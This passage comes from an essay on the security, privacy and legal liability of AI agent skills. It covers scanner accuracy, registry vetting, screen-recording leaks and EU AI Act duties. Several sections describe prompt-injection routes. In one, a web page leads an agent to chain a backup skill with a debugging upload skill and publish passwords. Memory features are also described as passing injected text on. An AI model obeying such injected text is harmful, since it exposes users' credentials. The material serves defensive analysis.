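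Most scanners examine a skill by itself, so one that reads stored passwords can look alarming even if it is a normal part of a password manager. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore took 2,887 cases that two scanners had both rated as risky and had a language model compare each skill with the documentation and code of the project it came from. The project still looked suspicious in only 15 cases, or 0.52 percent.

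This is strong evidence that scanner warnings greatly overstate the number of malicious skills. The 0.52 percent figure applies only to skills that had already triggered two warnings, not to all skills. The sample also left out ClawHub, where skills have no surrounding GitHub project to compare them with. An attacker could build a convincing project around a harmful skill, and a legitimate project can contain a carelessly written skill.

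### How well scanners perform

Guo and colleagues tested nine scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills that they treated as harmless. Sentry's scanner, which combines fixed rules with a language model, caught 98.4 percent of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the popular ones. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, flagged four popular skills but caught only 21.6 percent of the malicious ones.

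The researchers had generated most of the malicious skills to cover kinds of attack that are rare in practice. VirusTotal caught 87.9 percent of the 703 real ones, because most of these tried to install conventional malware. Attacks that consist only of written instructions were generally harder to catch. A scanner's rating can therefore depend as much on the test set as on the scanner.

What a warning means also depends on how common malicious skills are. If a scanner catches a share r of malicious skills and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, and a share m of all skills is malicious, then

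P(malicious, given a warning) = r × m / (r × m + f × (1 − m))

For Sentry's scanner, r is 0.984 and f is 937/4,000, or about 0.234. If 0.16 percent of skills are malicious, as in the second marketplace study, fewer than one warning in a hundred is correct. If 20 percent are malicious, as Cisco estimated for ClawHub, about half of the warnings are correct. The false-alarm rate may differ for less popular skills, but a user of an ordinary registry would still see mostly false alarms and might start to ignore the warnings.

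Scanners are improving. Ou and colleagues built one from small language models that a company can run on its own computers, without sending its files elsewhere. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was 0.905 out of 1 on Guo and colleagues' test and 0.807 on a test built from confirmed real cases.

### When two harmless skills meet

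Even a perfect check of each skill can miss a danger that arises when an agent uses several together. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup skill that saves copies of passwords and access keys in a shared folder. A debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from the same folder to a public website so that someone can help with a fault. Each skill does what its author intended, but an agent that runs the backup skill and then the debugging skill publishes the passwords and keys. An attacker could cause this with a prompt injection on a web page, without changing either skill.

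The number of combinations grows quickly, since n skills form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A user with 20 skills has 190 pairs, before counting longer chains. So far there is little evidence of how often such pairs cause trouble. Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub projects and confirmed 53 weaknesses within single skills but only two between skills. One of those two connected a skill for retrieving past conversations with a skill for sending Slack messages. A rule that blocks uploads to public websites would prevent the problem in the backup example whichever skills were involved, provided it also covers uploads made by scripts.

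### Open sharing or vetted registries

Open sharing lets one accountant who understands a difficult tax rule write a skill that thousands of offices can use. The SkillsBench results suggest that such skills can help considerably. Because a skill is a set of ordinary files, the clerk can read the instructions, change the approval limit and keep her own copy. Unlike the apps people built in Opal, that copy can't be withdrawn by a company.

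However, inspecting a skill doesn't help someone who can't read its scripts. In a vetted registry, someone else inspects it for them. OpenAI reviewed every ChatGPT plugin, an earlier kind of extension, before it entered the store, and plugins ran on their makers' servers instead of the user's computer. OpenAI closed the system in 2024 after few people adopted it, partly because making a plugin required programming knowledge. The large community marketplaces for skills don't require a review before a skill is listed.

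Vetting doesn't catch everything. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of skills from seven registries, followed by a manual review that confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were in three registries that already had security checks. A review also covers only the version the reviewer saw. A digital signature could show who published a skill and whether its files have changed since, but it would not have revealed the altered web page in the Air Security experiment.

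Open publication and vetting can work together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that marketplaces hold back skills with critical warnings until a person has reviewed them. Holzbauer and colleagues compared each skill with its surrounding project for about one cent per skill, so marketplaces could afford this check as a first filter. An office could then let its staff install only from a short list of reviewed skills, each fixed at one version and without instructions from outside pages. New skills would take longer to reach the clerk, but she could still suggest one from anywhere. The delay seems worth accepting for people who can't judge a script themselves.

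### What a recording can give away

The clerk may also publish a skill of her own, and a recorded skill can contain more than she meant to share. The recording may capture her password if she signs in to the accounting program, or a colleague's message if one appears on the screen. If the microphone is on, Anthropic's recorder may also pick up a conversation at the next desk.

OpenAI advises users to choose realistic inputs but avoid secrets and sensitive data. A real invoice may contain a supplier's bank details, so the clerk would do better to make up a realistic one. She should also sign in before she starts and close her mail and chat windows unless the task needs them. OpenAI's guide does not specify how long the company keeps recordings. The screenshots that Anthropic keeps with the task can show a password or a private message, as a video can.

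A secret can also end up in the skill file if the model treats a typed value as part of the procedure. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found passwords or access keys written into 34 skills on ClawHub. Some of the skills' creators had included them by accident, and others on purpose as part of an attack. No published work, including their report, connects such leaks with screen recording, but the clerk should search her draft for secrets before she shares it.

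The Chronicle feature gives OpenAI's agent a memory of what has been on the user's screen, which captures more than a recording of one task. OpenAI warns that Chronicle increases the risk of prompt injection. A web page or e-mail that the user only glanced at can contain text aimed at the agent, and the memory may pass that text on. With an ordinary recording, the user can at least decide which windows are open.

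### Who answers for a configured system

If the clerk's agent pays the wrong supplier, contracts and national liability law determine who bears the loss. The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) instead sets out who must ensure that a system complies with the Act. The "provider" develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under the provider's own name. A "deployer" uses the system in its work. The provider has most of the duties for high-risk systems, including managing risks, preparing technical documentation and assessing whether the system complies with the law.

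Under Article 25 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a deployer or another party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially changes one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last rule explicitly includes general-purpose systems, so it is the most relevant to people who configure agents.

The Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use, but not entering invoices. If the clerk adapts her skill to read applications and rank the candidates, the model and the software stay the same, but their purpose changes, and her employer would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The Act exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks, but never those that involve profiling people, and ranking candidates normally involves profiling. Some doubt remains because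 the Act does not mention skill files and defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider specifies in instructions and advertising.

The original provider must then give the new one the information and help it needs, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. If the company behind the agent has ruled this out, the clerk's employer would have to document a system whose workings it cannot examine. The employer would still have this responsibility if the clerk downloaded a ranking skill instead of writing one. Article 25 requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing to help the provider, but it exempts those who publish tools under a free and open-source licence.

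The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 2 exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The clerk can let an agent sort her household bills without taking on these duties, but the exemption does not cover using the same skill for her employer.
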